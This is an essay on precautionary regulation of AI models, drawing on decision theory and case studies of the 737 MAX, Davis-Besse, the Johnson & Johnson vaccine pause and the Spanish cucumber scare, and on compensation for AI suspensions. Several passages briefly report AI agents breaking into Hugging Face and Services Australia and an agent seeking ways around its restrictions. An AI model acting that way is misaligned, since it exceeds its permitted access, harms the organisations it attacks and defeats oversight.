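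One reply to Sunstein is that the risks on each side are often very unequal. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing*, a blog post from an advocacy group, compares drilling for oil at sea, which could cause a catastrophe, with saving energy instead, which carries no appreciable risk. Some measures against AI models are similarly safe. Ordering a developer to keep its logs endangers nobody, and a one-week delay in publishing weights will rarely do much harm. The reply is weaker when the measure is suspending a model that many people already use, especially if they use it for defence.

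A regulator should also demand evidence for the risks of acting. A general warning that defenders will suffer is no better as evidence than an anonymous post claiming that Heron is dangerous. A security firm can provide useful evidence by listing the flaws it found with Heron last month and showing that other tools missed them.

Sunstein has since defended limited forms of precaution. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he argues that regulators who can't tell how large or likely an irreversible harm is should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. He also supports special precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible. His objection therefore defeats the strong principle but not the five-step argument. It mainly challenges the fourth step, which a regulator has to justify separately for each measure. Regulators can often justify a short delay in publishing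 weights, but often can't justify suspending a popular model indefinitely.

### Deciding without reliable probabilities

Regulators can rarely estimate this probability well, but a rough range is often enough. If the regulator is confident that the probability is between 5% and 25%, for example, it should restrict Heron, because restriction is the best option throughout that range.

If the chance that a report is true could be anywhere from 10% to 50%, the best option depends on where in that range it falls. A cautious regulator could act on the highest credible figure, which here would mean a suspension. But weaker evidence gives a wider range, so a vague report with a range of 0% to 50% would lead to a suspension, while a carefully studied one with a top figure of 25% would lead only to a restriction. A regulator that used this rule would need to require some checkable evidence before acting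 and let the measure expire quickly.

The size of the loss may be even harder to estimate. If an attack would cost €100 billion instead of €10 billion, the restriction is worthwhile above a probability of 0.25%, and the suspension is the better choice above about 3.2%. The regulator should then restrict Heron even after the negative test, when the probability is 0.6%. The rule is therefore easy to abuse, since anyone can justify a restriction by imagining a bigger disaster. The regulator should require an explanation of how the model would cause a loss of that size and what stops attackers from causing it now, without the model.

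The rule also treats a 10% chance of losing €10 billion as equivalent to losing €1 billion for certain, and many people don't. Sunstein notes that most people would rather lose $20 for certain than face a 1% chance of losing $1,980, although the gamble costs slightly less on average. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that the belief that bad outcomes deserve extra weight, even when the odds are known, is a better basis for precaution than a dislike of unknown odds. If the regulator gave double weight to the loss from an attack, for example, its thresholds would halve, to 1.25% and about 16%.

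The most extreme approach, called maximin, ignores probabilities and chooses the option with the least bad worst case. It favours suspending Heron, since losing €200 million is better than losing €10 billion. But it would also favour suspending almost any model after almost any accusation, and it gives no clear answer if suspension could itself lead to disaster by weakening defenders.

In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued for using maximin only when reliable probabilities are unavailable, people have little to gain beyond what the safest option guarantees, and the other options could have unacceptable outcomes. A short delay in publishing a model's weights comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, but suspending a model used by hundreds of millions of people doesn't, because they have a lot to lose. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) rejects Gardiner's proposal and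 argues that a handful of practices from navigation match people's intuitions about precaution better than his single principle.

Economists have also looked for policies that work tolerably well under any possibility the regulator can't rule out. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) considers a firm that knows at least as much as its regulator and doesn't bear all the harm it might cause. In the model, people learn about the technology's dangers by using it more widely and by waiting. The regulator doesn't know how much the firm will learn or exactly what the firm wants.

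In this model, an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee. It caps how far the firm can expand the technology in each period, and the regulator raises the cap as reassuring evidence arrives. The firm can always go more slowly, so society benefits if it learns something alarming and holds back, while the cap limits the damage if it is too optimistic. A related paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), shows why the cap should be a hard limit. Without one, a firm may keep finding enough good news to continue when the regulator, with the same information, would stop, and the worst-case losses then have no upper bound.

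The result still depends partly on probabilities, because Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the regulator starts with an estimate of how likely the technology is to be dangerous. They also assume that the firm can never scale the technology back. This is true once a model's weights are published, but a firm can scale back a model that runs only on its own servers.

Limiting how quickly hosted models are released could still be useful. Northmoor might offer a new version of Heron to 1,000 vetted users, then to 100,000 people, and then to everyone, with a few weeks between stages. If a credible report arrived during the second stage, the regulator could hold the release there while it tested the claim. Existing users would keep their access and might find problems the testers had missed, while far fewer potential attackers would have access than after a full release.

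## What happened when other regulators acted or waited

In three earlier cases, US regulators had to decide whether to act before they knew how serious a danger was. In 2001, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) let the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio run for seven weeks past an inspection deadline. In 2018, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let the Boeing 737 MAX keep flying after a fatal crash. In 2021, two health agencies paused Johnson & Johnson's Covid vaccine after six reports of a rare kind of blood clot.

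### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Suspicion soon fell on MCAS, flight control software that pushes the nose down when a sensor indicates it is too high. Good Morning America noted that Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilot manual.

The FAA issued a safety directive on 7 November, according to FlightGlobal. This was milder than two other steps it could have taken: grounding the aircraft until Boeing changed the software, or requiring pilots to practise the failure in a simulator. According to a hearing memo from the U.S. House of Representatives (2019), the directive referred crews to existing procedures and warned of "possible impact with terrain". The directive did not name MCAS. Meanwhile, Boeing worked on a software fix.

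The FAA finished a risk analysis on 3 December and estimated that the MAX could have 15 more fatal accidents over the fleet's life of about 45 years if nobody corrected the problem. AINonline's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) adds that the agency expected 99 out of 100 crews to follow the directive and react successfully within 10 seconds.

An average of one crash every three years would be terrible for a modern airliner, but it implies a fairly small risk over a few months. If the 15 accidents were spread evenly over 45 years, the chance of at least one in the next 97 days would be

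$$1 - e^{-15 \times 97/(45 \times 365)} \approx 8.5\%.$$

The FAA's analysis implied an even lower chance, because airlines then had only a few hundred of the aircraft and expected to fly thousands. An official who trusted the analysis could therefore have believed there was time to wait for the new software.

But there were good reasons to distrust the FAA's accident estimate. It depended heavily on how pilots would react in a cockpit full of alarms. If one crew in ten failed instead of one in 100, the same method would predict about ten times as many accidents. The Lion Air crash had also come only 17 months after the 737 MAX's first passenger flight. A crash that early in such a small fleet would have been extraordinarily bad luck if the estimate was right, so it was more likely that the estimate was too low.

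On 10 March 2019, 97 days after the analysis, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed and killed all 157 people on board. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and Indonesia followed within hours. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the EU acted on 12 March, while the FAA said its review had found no basis for a grounding. Canada grounded the MAX on 13 March, citing satellite data that suggested the two flights had followed similar paths. The United States had the best access to Boeing's engineers but was among the last to act, grounding the aircraft later that day and citing refined satellite data and evidence from the crash site. Other regulators had acted before they knew the cause because they considered two crashes of a new aircraft in five months sufficient reason.

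The MAX did not return to service in the United States until late 2020. The House Transportation Committee's investigation blamed Boeing's technical assumptions and lack of transparency, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", according to KSL's *US House report*. Democratic staff wrote the report, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*. The committee titled its section on the risk analysis "Gambling with the Public's Safety". The FAA played down the analysis's importance and said it had used it to validate its response to the first crash, according to Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019).

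The FAA had an option between a grounding and a reminder to pilots. It could have described MCAS in the directive and required simulator practice within weeks. That would have cost far less than a grounding and might have given the Ethiopian crew a better chance.

### The Davis-Besse reactor

In spring 2001, inspectors at a nuclear plant in South Carolina found large cracks in the nozzles, the metal tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. If a nozzle broke off, cooling water would escape through the hole. In August, the NRC asked the owners of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect them by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until the plant shut down for refuelling at the end of March 2002.

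*Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, reconstructs what the NRC knew. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles and leaks, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably did too. NRC rules allow no leakage through this part of a reactor. But officials believed they needed direct proof of a leak to order a shutdown under that rule, and they couldn't get that proof without shutting the reactor down, which GAO called a "Catch-22".

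The staff therefore drafted an order on different grounds, that a hazardous condition might exist. In late November, the NRC told FirstEnergy that the order had gone to the commissioners and asked whether the company could do anything to avoid it. The next day, FirstEnergy offered to shut down by 16 February and, until then, to run the reactor slightly cooler and assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle failed. The NRC accepted within days. One official dismissed the measures as "window dressing", and the NRC later learned that the operator would also have other duties.

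The NRC had estimated a 1 in 50 chance per year that a nozzle would fail and cause a serious leak, and a 1 in 370 chance that such a leak would damage the reactor core. Together these give

$$\frac{1}{50} \times \frac{1}{370} \approx \frac{1}{18{,}500}$$

per year. The NRC converted this to 1 in 200,000 for the seven-week delay, although a simple proportion gives about 1 in 144,000. Even the lower figure was ten times the level that NRC guidance suggested for temporarily relaxing a plant's technical rules. Officials replied that the delay was short and that they had accepted much higher risks elsewhere.

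After the shutdown, workers found the cracks that the staff had predicted. On 7 March they also found a pineapple-sized hole that nobody at the NRC had expected, where boric acid in the leaking water had eaten through the six-inch steel lid. Only a thin stainless steel lining, which was not designed to hold the pressure, had kept the water in, and it had begun to bulge and crack. The NRC's preliminary estimate was that the lid could have lasted another 2 to 13 months.

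The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) put the added chance of core damage over the year before the discovery at 6 in 1,000. That is over 100 times the annual estimate from 2001, but it includes the risk from defects in the emergency pumps and drainage, which the 2001 estimate left out. For the damaged lid alone, the NRC found an added risk of more than 1 in 10,000, at least about twice the 2001 estimate.

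FirstEnergy had also misled the NRC. According to the Justice Department's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006), the company admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements to keep the plant running past 31 December. For example, they claimed to have inspected areas that nobody could inspect. The NRC separately fined the company $5.45 million, the largest fine the agency had issued until then (NRC, 2006).

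The deception doesn't fully excuse the regulator. Its inspectors knew that boric acid kept clogging the plant's air filters and that workers had cleaned the air coolers 28 times in less than three years, but they didn't know what these signs meant. The NRC inspected the plant less because it considered FirstEnergy a good performer. French regulators had responded to similar cracks with extensive inspections at every refuelling, and Japan had replaced the most vulnerable lids before finding any cracks.

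### Was the NRC's decision reasonable?

The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown, and that it appeared to demand absolute proof of danger. The commission's chairman, Richard Meserve, rejected both findings. He replied that the expert staff had unanimously seen no significant safety concern in the short delay, and that the inspection had confirmed their predictions about the cracks (Meserve, 2003). He called it "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to criticise the staff for corrosion they hadn't known about.

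NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, argued instead that the cracks and leaks found in the same inspection confirmed the concerns the NRC had overruled. Both sides have a point, because the staff had predicted a leak that would break the rules but not an imminent accident.

Meserve is right that nobody should blame the staff for failing to guess the size of the hole. But GAO's consultants thought the NRC should have anticipated some corrosion, since research and French experience had shown that boric acid could cause it. The agency had recognised the possibility in a 1994 memo, but thought corrosion would take at least six to nine years to weaken a lid. GAO also found less agreement than Meserve described. Some staff worried about the delay, and one official told the auditors he had favoured a shutdown by the end of December because the data were too poor to rule out a broken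 nozzle.

GAO said it did "not necessarily question" the decision itself, but it criticised the NRC for using guidance written for licence changes, setting an unrealistically high standard of evidence and keeping no record of key meetings. GAO recommended specific guidance on when to shut down a plant, which the NRC said it didn't need. In its 28 years, the NRC had ordered only one operating plant to shut down, after finding control room staff asleep in 1987.

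### The Johnson & Johnson vaccine

On 13 April 2021, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended pausing use of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. Doctors had reported six women with clots in the veins that drain the brain and low counts of platelets, the blood cells that help form clots. Nearly 7 million people had received the vaccine. The agencies could have kept the vaccine in use with a warning or limited it to older people, but they didn't yet know who was at risk or how many cases doctors had missed. They also wanted to tell doctors that heparin, a standard treatment for clots, could make this condition worse.

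The pause lasted ten days. By the end, the agencies knew of 15 cases, all in women, 13 of whom were aged 18 to 49. The rate was about 7 cases per million vaccinated women in that age group and fewer than 1 per million among older women.

A panel of outside advisers met twice in those ten days and then supported resuming use of the vaccine for all adults. *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (MacNeil, Su and Broder, 2021) describes the conditions, which were a new warning about clots in women under 50 and efforts to educate people about the risk. According to the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness's summary of the model behind the advice, resuming vaccination at half the earlier rate would prevent between 586 and 1,435 Covid deaths over six months, with about 26 clotting cases expected.

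The balance was much closer for younger women. The model predicted that every million doses given to them would cause 7 clotting cases and prevent 6 deaths and 297 hospital admissions. A young woman who could easily get one of the two other vaccines had little reason to accept the extra risk. In May 2022, after counting 60 clotting cases, nine of them fatal, the FDA limited the vaccine mostly to adults who couldn't or wouldn't take another one. The agencies had answered the urgent questions during the pause but hadn't settled how to use the vaccine in the long term.

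Researchers disagree on whether the pause damaged trust in vaccines. Polls soon afterwards showed less confidence in Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, but an effect on vaccination in general is harder to establish. The number of Americans vaccinated each day peaked in mid-April and then fell, which is consistent with a loss of trust. But by then most people who were eager for a vaccine had already had one, so the number would probably have fallen anyway. Concealing the cases could also have damaged trust, perhaps more, if people had later learned of them.

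### Evidence, reversibility and closeness to industry

| | 737 MAX | Davis-Besse | Johnson & Johnson vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence at the time | One crash, a suspected cause and an estimate of 15 more crashes over 45 years | Cracks and leaks in six similar reactors, but no confirmed leak in this one | Six clotting cases among nearly 7 million people |
| Cost of acting | Airlines lose the use of the aircraft | The plant shuts down about seven weeks sooner | Some people wait or take another vaccine |
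| Harm from waiting | Deaths in another crash | A possible core meltdown | More clots, some of them fatal |
| Main source of information | Boeing and the crash investigation | The plant's owner | Doctors' reports to a government system |

Only the health agencies acted at once, and the disruption that acting would cause explains this better than the strength of the evidence does. The health agencies' evidence, six cases among millions of people, was arguably weaker than a crash with a suspected cause or leaks in every similar reactor. But Johnson & Johnson's vaccine accounted for less than 5% of the doses Americans had received, and there were two alternatives. Disruption can't be the whole explanation, though, because Davis-Besse had to shut down within months anyway and the NRC still agreed to wait.

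Officials could lift all three restrictions, whereas a crash or a meltdown is irreversible. Under the expected-loss rule, this favours a short restriction while investigators learn more. The pause worked well because the agencies had a question they could answer in days. A short grounding of the MAX in November 2018 would have taught the FAA less unless it had used the time to test how ordinary crews reacted to an MCAS failure.

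The FAA and the NRC also depended heavily on the companies they regulated. Boeing employees did certification work for the FAA, which sometimes overruled its own experts, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. The health agencies could learn about clots from doctors who had no stake in the vaccine. The agencies also had a strong reason not to pause, since the government was trying to vaccinate the whole country. These three cases show why a regulator shouldn't rely on the company for most of its evidence, though they can't prove that independent information leads to faster action.

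AI regulators are currently closer to the NRC's position, because developers hold the logs and no AI reporting system gathers cases from as many independent observers as the vaccine system did. The NRC couldn't inspect the reactor's lid while the plant was running, but testers can examine a copy of an AI model while customers keep using it. A regulator with access to the model can therefore gather evidence without first having to justify a shutdown.

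### Where the comparison with AI fails

The most obvious difference is that AI has no long accident record. Doctors knew roughly how often such clots occur in unvaccinated people, so they could see that six cases with low platelets were unusual. Engineers had decades of data on pumps, valves and human error. Nobody has comparable data on how often a jailbroken model leads to a serious attack, so an AI regulator's version of the NRC's "1 in 50" would be mostly guesswork. Even so, the older industries' numbers were less reliable than they looked. The FAA misjudged how pilots would react and the NRC left out corrosion, so an AI regulator, with less data, has even more reason to check what its estimate omits.

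AI models also change much faster than aircraft or reactors. Evidence from the first MAX crash applied to every MAX until Boeing changed the design. A developer can replace a model or its safeguards within days, so old evidence becomes less useful, but restrictions can also be shorter. Boeing took about 20 months to return the MAX to service in the United States, whereas Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 in less than three weeks.

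The third difference is that misuse, unlike the failure of a cracked reactor nozzle, depends on people who are trying to cause harm and who look for the weakest safeguard. The chance of harm from a jailbreak therefore depends on who learns about it and what they want, and it may rise sharply on the day someone posts it online.

Adversaries also change which measures work. A warning about clots helps because patients and doctors want to avoid them, but a detailed public warning about a jailbreak may teach attackers how to use it. When the agencies paused one vaccine, people could switch to two others that didn't carry the same clotting risk, which made the pause less disruptive without making it less effective. Alternatives also make suspending an AI model less disruptive, but they make the suspension less effective because attackers can switch too.

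The comparison works better for accidents than for misuse. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, investigators faced questions familiar to the NRC, such as which early signs staff had noticed and why nobody had acted on them. But the comparison is imperfect even for accidents, because an agent that looks for ways around its restrictions behaves less predictably than corroding steel.

### Judging decisions by their outcomes

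People tend to judge a decision by how it turned out. In a 1988 experiment by the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey, participants were told about a doctor's decision to perform a risky heart operation. They rated the decision as worse if the patient died than if the patient lived, even though the doctor had the same information beforehand in both cases.

The FAA's own analysis had implied only a small chance of a crash in those months, though the second MAX crash makes its decision look indefensible. The better criticism is that officials had reasons to doubt the analysis at the time. Hindsight can bias judgments of Davis-Besse in both directions, because the hole in the lid makes the delay look reckless while the lack of an accident makes it look acceptable. One reason GAO gave for not questioning the decision was that no accident had happened during the delay, which is a poor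 reason because the plant could have been lucky. The risk estimate was above the NRC's usual limits before anyone knew about the hole, and that is a good reason to criticise the decision whatever happened next.

The choice of cases creates a similar bias. Early action looks wise in all three because the dangers turned out to be real. It would look careless in a list of false alarms, such as when German officials wrongly blamed Spanish cucumbers for a food-poisoning outbreak in 2011. These three cases therefore can't show how often early action is right.

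A later reviewer can correct for some of this only if officials recorded what they knew and their reasons for the decision. The NRC sent FirstEnergy its written assessment a year after the decision, when the hole had already been found. GAO couldn't tell from the agency's records whether the decision had been reasonable or whether the company's finances had influenced it.

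## Who pays for an intervention

The NRC's inspector general blamed the delayed shutdown at Davis-Besse largely on what shutting down earlier would have cost the plant's owner. Officials might be more willing to intervene if someone else shared such costs, but they might intervene too readily if they could ignore them. When a government restricts an AI model for safety reasons, the developer and its customers normally bear their own losses, even if the report that prompted the restriction turns out to be false.

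### What the June suspension cost

There is no reliable public estimate of what the 18-day suspension of Claude Fable 5 cost. Most of the evidence comes from people who lost access and had a reason to stress the damage.

Anthropic lost sales of its newest model but probably kept some of that income, because customers could still use Opus 4.8. VTC News' *Người dùng Claude Fable 5 chật vật đòi tiền từ Anthropic* reports that the company also offered partial refunds to people who had bought or upgraded a subscription between 9 and 14 June. Customers in the EU had more success getting refunds than Americans, because EU law lets consumers cancel many online purchases within 14 days. Some users who had paid $220 could get only half of it back, according to 新智元's *Fable 5被禁，Anthropic开始退钱了* (2026).

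Subscribers who stayed also got less than Anthropic had promised. Their plans were supposed to include two weeks of Fable 5, but they got about ten days, the last seven at half the weekly limit, according to Rambler's *Пользователи оказались недовольны возвращением ИИ Fable 5* (2026), which draws on Reddit complaints.

Businesses had to plan without knowing how long the suspension would last. Vercel, which sells access to many developers' models through one gateway, told customers it didn't know "if or when" Fable 5 would return, according to devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*. The order also created work for companies that had never used the model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls to check the nationality of AI users.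 Harvey (2026), in *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide*, says buyers now have to think about the geopolitics of a model's origin.

Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to the models. The UK AI Security Institute, which was evaluating the models at the time, also lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The order therefore interrupted independent testing of the models that worried the government.

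The loss to security defenders is the hardest to judge. Even their open letter against the order said that Fable 5's protections against offensive use were so aggressive that security people joked about them on launch day (quoted in Defense One, 2026). Defenders can't have relied heavily on a three-day-old model that refused much of their work, though they could still use it to write and repair ordinary code. Zack Korman, co-founder of an AI security start-up, pointed out that most defenders had no access to Mythos anyway, according to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. Nobody has publicly linked a successful attack to the suspension, but such a link would be very hard to establish.

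Anthropic's competitors gained some of what it lost. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu AI moved to fill the gap with its GLM-5.2 model. A regulator weighing the cost of a suspension shouldn't count all of the developer's lost sales, because customers who switch to a good substitute lose much less than the developer does.

### Who loses when the model stays online

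If the danger is real and the regulator does nothing, many of the losses fall on people who never chose to use the model. For example, Hugging Face and Services Australia both had to investigate and repair break-ins by OpenAI's agents, although no regulator had considered and rejected a restriction in either case.

A victim who wants compensation must trace the attack to a particular model and usually prove that the developer was at fault. The attacker may be impossible to find or unable to pay. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will help some victims, because it covers software and doesn't require them to prove negligence. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. But only individuals can claim under it, so a hacked hospital couldn't use it to recover lost income.

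### Why a lawful order usually brings no compensation

Virginia once ordered landowners to cut down red cedars that could spread a disease to nearby apple orchards, and it did not compensate them for the value of the trees. The US Supreme Court allowed this in *Miller v. Schoene* (1928). The usual justification is that nobody has a right to endanger others, so a government doesn't owe compensation for preventing the danger. Governments would also regulate much less if they had to compensate everyone who lost money from a safety rule.

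That justification is much weaker when the danger never existed. Under German police law, if the police act against someone who reasonably appeared dangerous but wasn't, courts can award compensation, provided the person did not cause the false appearance. A developer whose missing logs made a report look credible would have a poor claim under such a rule.

The US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, but courts rarely require it for temporary restrictions. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building was not automatically a taking. Customers have an even weaker claim. During the First World War, the government requisitioned a steel company's entire output, and Omnia lost a valuable contract to buy some of it. The Supreme Court refused compensation in *Omnia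 Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), because the government had taken the steel and only prevented the contract from being carried out. A company that loses access to Fable 5 is in much the same position as Omnia.

Governments sometimes compensate people for losses caused by an intervention. In *Yancey v. United States* (1990), a federal appeals court upheld compensation for turkey farmers whose healthy flock had lost most of its value under a bird flu quarantine. The US Department of Agriculture also pays farmers for birds that it orders them to kill, but generally not for birds that have already died of the disease. This gives farmers a reason to report an outbreak early.

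### Claims against the EU and the US government

A developer can claim damages from the EU only if an EU institution breached a rule meant to protect individuals, the breach was "sufficiently serious", and it directly caused the developer's loss. When the institution has a lot of discretion, a breach is serious enough only if the institution clearly and gravely ignored the limits of that discretion.

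The Court of Justice set out these conditions in *Bergaderm* (2000). The Commission had restricted a substance in sun creams because of a suspected cancer risk. A French manufacturer that went into liquidation blamed the restriction and sued, but lost. An AI developer would likewise get no compensation if the AI Office investigated a report carefully but reached the wrong conclusion.

The developer would have a better chance of winning damages if the AI Office had refused to hear it. The Commission blocked a merger between Schneider Electric and Legrand, two makers of electrical equipment, without giving Schneider a proper chance to answer one of its objections. EU judges held that this breach was serious enough to make the Commission liable. But in 2009 the Court of Justice limited the damages to the extra cost of taking part in a second review, a tiny fraction of the €1.66 billion Schneider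 sought. A developer that proves a procedural breach still has to show that a fair hearing would have kept its model online.

In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act lets people ask a court to set aside an unlawful order but doesn't let them claim damages. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows some negligence claims, but not over decisions that involve policy judgement, which include most emergency safety orders.

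In March 1989, an anonymous caller told the American embassy in Santiago that someone had put cyanide in Chilean fruit. Inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found traces in two grapes, and the agency blocked Chilean fruit for several days. Growers and importers later argued that the FDA's laboratory had bungled the tests. In *Fisher Bros. Sales v. United States* (1995), an appeals court rejected their claims under the exclusion because the losses came from the FDA commissioner's decision to stop the fruit, which was a policy judgement.

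Congress can make an exception afterward. When the FDA wrongly reported a pesticide on one family's spinach in the 1960s, Congress passed a special law that let the growers sue, and they won. A developer as unpopular with the government as Anthropic was in June could hardly count on Congress to do the same.

### Security for an injunction

A private party that asks an American federal court for a preliminary injunction must normally post security, a sum that compensates the other side if the injunction turns out to be wrong. Without a bond, the other side usually can't recover its losses, as the Supreme Court noted in *W.R. Grace & Co. v. Local Union 759* (1983). The federal government doesn't have to post security.

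Florida's rules let a judge decide whether the state must post a bond. If the judge grants Florida's request to stop OpenAI from developing new models but doesn't require a bond, and a later ruling finds the order unjustified, OpenAI will probably bear the loss. A bond covering the full cost of such a pause could be so large that no state would ask for the pause. A judge could instead require a modest bond for the broadest parts of the order and none for the parts about children's data, where the risk of an expensive mistake is smaller.

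### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, is the only customer publicly known to have sued over the June order. It filed suit in the federal court in Washington on 23 June. The defendants included Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

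Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it called integral to its platform. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the export control and emergency powers statutes and violated the Administrative Procedure Act. Harvard Law Review noted that Legion also argued that the models were "informational materials", which the emergency powers statute protects. Legion wanted the court to set the order aside and suspend it during the case.

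Legion called its harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", arguing that competitors would get ahead while its engineers lacked the best model. That was probably an exaggeration, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when it went offline. Legion had managed without it until that week, and its competitors had lost it too. But Legion had a point about the lack of a remedy, since it was unlikely to be compensated later even if the order was unlawful.

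The legal arguments were stronger than the claim of harm, but Legion would still have faced obstacles. One was that export controls are exempt from most of the Administrative Procedure Act. In *FedEx Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2020), the same court had dismissed a delivery company's challenge to the department's export rules. However, those rules were published and applied to every carrier, whereas the order against Anthropic was a private letter with a novel reading of the word "export".

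The court never ruled on any of this. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reports that Legion voluntarily dropped its claims within days of the controls ending. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes one of Legion's lawyers, who said the case was about whether an agency can shut off AI services "without warning, without evidence, and without process". A short suspension will nearly always end before a court can answer that question.

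### The Spanish cucumbers

In May 2011, people in northern Germany began to fall ill with a strain of *E. coli* that damaged many patients' kidneys. The outbreak sickened about 3,800 people in Germany and killed 53 of them.

Early interviews with patients pointed to raw vegetables. On 25 May, federal health officials advised people to avoid raw tomatoes, cucumbers and lettuce, especially in the north. The next day, Hamburg's health minister, Cornelia Prüfer-Storcks, announced that the city's laboratory had found dangerous *E. coli* on four cucumbers, three of them from Spain, and named Spanish cucumbers as a source of the outbreak. The laboratory had not yet established whether the bacteria belonged to the outbreak strain, and on 31 May further tests showed that they did not.

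By then shoppers across Europe had stopped buying cucumbers, and many avoided other salad vegetables too. Spanish growers estimated their losses at €200 million a week. Russia banned vegetable imports from the whole EU. In June, German investigators traced the outbreak to sprouts from a farm in Lower Saxony, and European scientists later identified fenugreek seeds imported from Egypt as the likely origin.

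Prüfer-Storcks defended the announcement because the cucumbers did carry bacteria that could make people ill. That was a good reason to take them off the shelves and name the batches, but not to blame them for the outbreak. People were dying, so waiting for certainty before acting would have been wrong. But the decisive test took only five more days, and in the meantime Hamburg could have withdrawn the suspect batches and told people to follow the existing federal advice on raw vegetables. Blaming Spanish cucumbers for the outbreak added little protection, and it may have led some people to think that other food, including sprouts, was safe.

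The EU paid growers about €227 million, of which roughly €71 million went to Spain. The scheme covered cucumbers, tomatoes, lettuces, courgettes and peppers that growers couldn't sell between 26 May and the end of June. The Commission first proposed paying 30% of the normal price, then raised this to 50% after governments protested. The World Health Organization has cited total losses of $1.3 billion for farmers and industry, of which the payments covered perhaps a quarter. The money came from the EU's farm budget, and Hamburg, which had made the mistake, didn't have to contribute.

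Frunet, a produce company from the Málaga area whose cucumbers were among those under suspicion, sued Hamburg for about €2.3 million. In October 2015, a regional court in the city ruled at first instance that Hamburg was liable in principle. The ruling came more than four years after the warning, too late to rescue any company that had run out of money in the summer of 2011. Growers whose cucumbers had not been tested would have struggled to bring such a claim, although they also lost sales because of the warning.

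A public fund can pay thousands of people quickly without deciding who was at fault. A lawsuit can hold the responsible authority to account, but it helps few of the victims. Losses from an AI suspension would be harder to compensate because, unlike vegetables, the two weeks a programmer loses with a particular model have no market price.

### Five ways to allocate the cost

| Who pays | Developer's care | Regulator's willingness to act | Honesty of reports |
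|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Strong | High, perhaps too high | Developers may hide problems, and rivals may exaggerate them |
| The state, for false alarms | Weaker, unless payment has conditions | Lower if the agency feels the cost | Developers can admit doubts at less risk |
| An industry fund | Weaker, because rivals share the cost | Little changed | Rivals gain less from a false accusation |
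| An insurer | Depends on whether the insurer checks the developer's safeguards | Little changed | The developer must be frank with its insurer, but may fear a higher premium |
| The accuser, for an abusive claim | Little changed | Little changed | Fewer malicious reports, but also fewer honest ones if the rule covers mistakes |

The first rule is close to current practice, except that customers bear their own losses too. It gives developers a good reason to build strong safeguards and keep records that could quickly clear them. But a developer can also reduce its expected loss by hiding a failure, and the regulator can impose a huge cost without paying any of it.

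The second rule would make the regulator take that cost seriously. Suppose officials want to prevent harm but ignore any cost outside their own budget. Suspending Heron, the invented model, would cost €200 million and prevent an expected €1 billion of harm if the report is true. If Heron's developer pays, officials suspend it whenever there is any chance at all that the report is true. If their agency must repay the €200 million after a false alarm, they suspend it only when

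$$1000p > 200(1-p),$$

which means a probability above about 17%. That is close to the 20% at which a suspension becomes better for society than doing nothing.

But officials may get little credit for an attack that never happens. If they count only a tenth of the harm they prevent, the threshold rises to about 67%, and the agency will ignore many reports that it should act on. Paying from the national treasury would avoid this problem, but then officials would feel less of the cost. Publishing each payment alongside the reasons for the suspension might be a reasonable compromise.

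Someone also has to decide which alarms were false. The government has never conceded that the June alarm was false, and it could argue that the new classifier proves there was something to fix. An agency that pays only when it admits a mistake will seldom admit one, so an independent reviewer should decide. The reviewer could require the developer to show that it kept its logs and cooperated, and could limit payment to part of the loss, as the EU did with its growers. Small customers should probably be compensated first, because they couldn't have prevented the alarm and are the least able to survive the loss.

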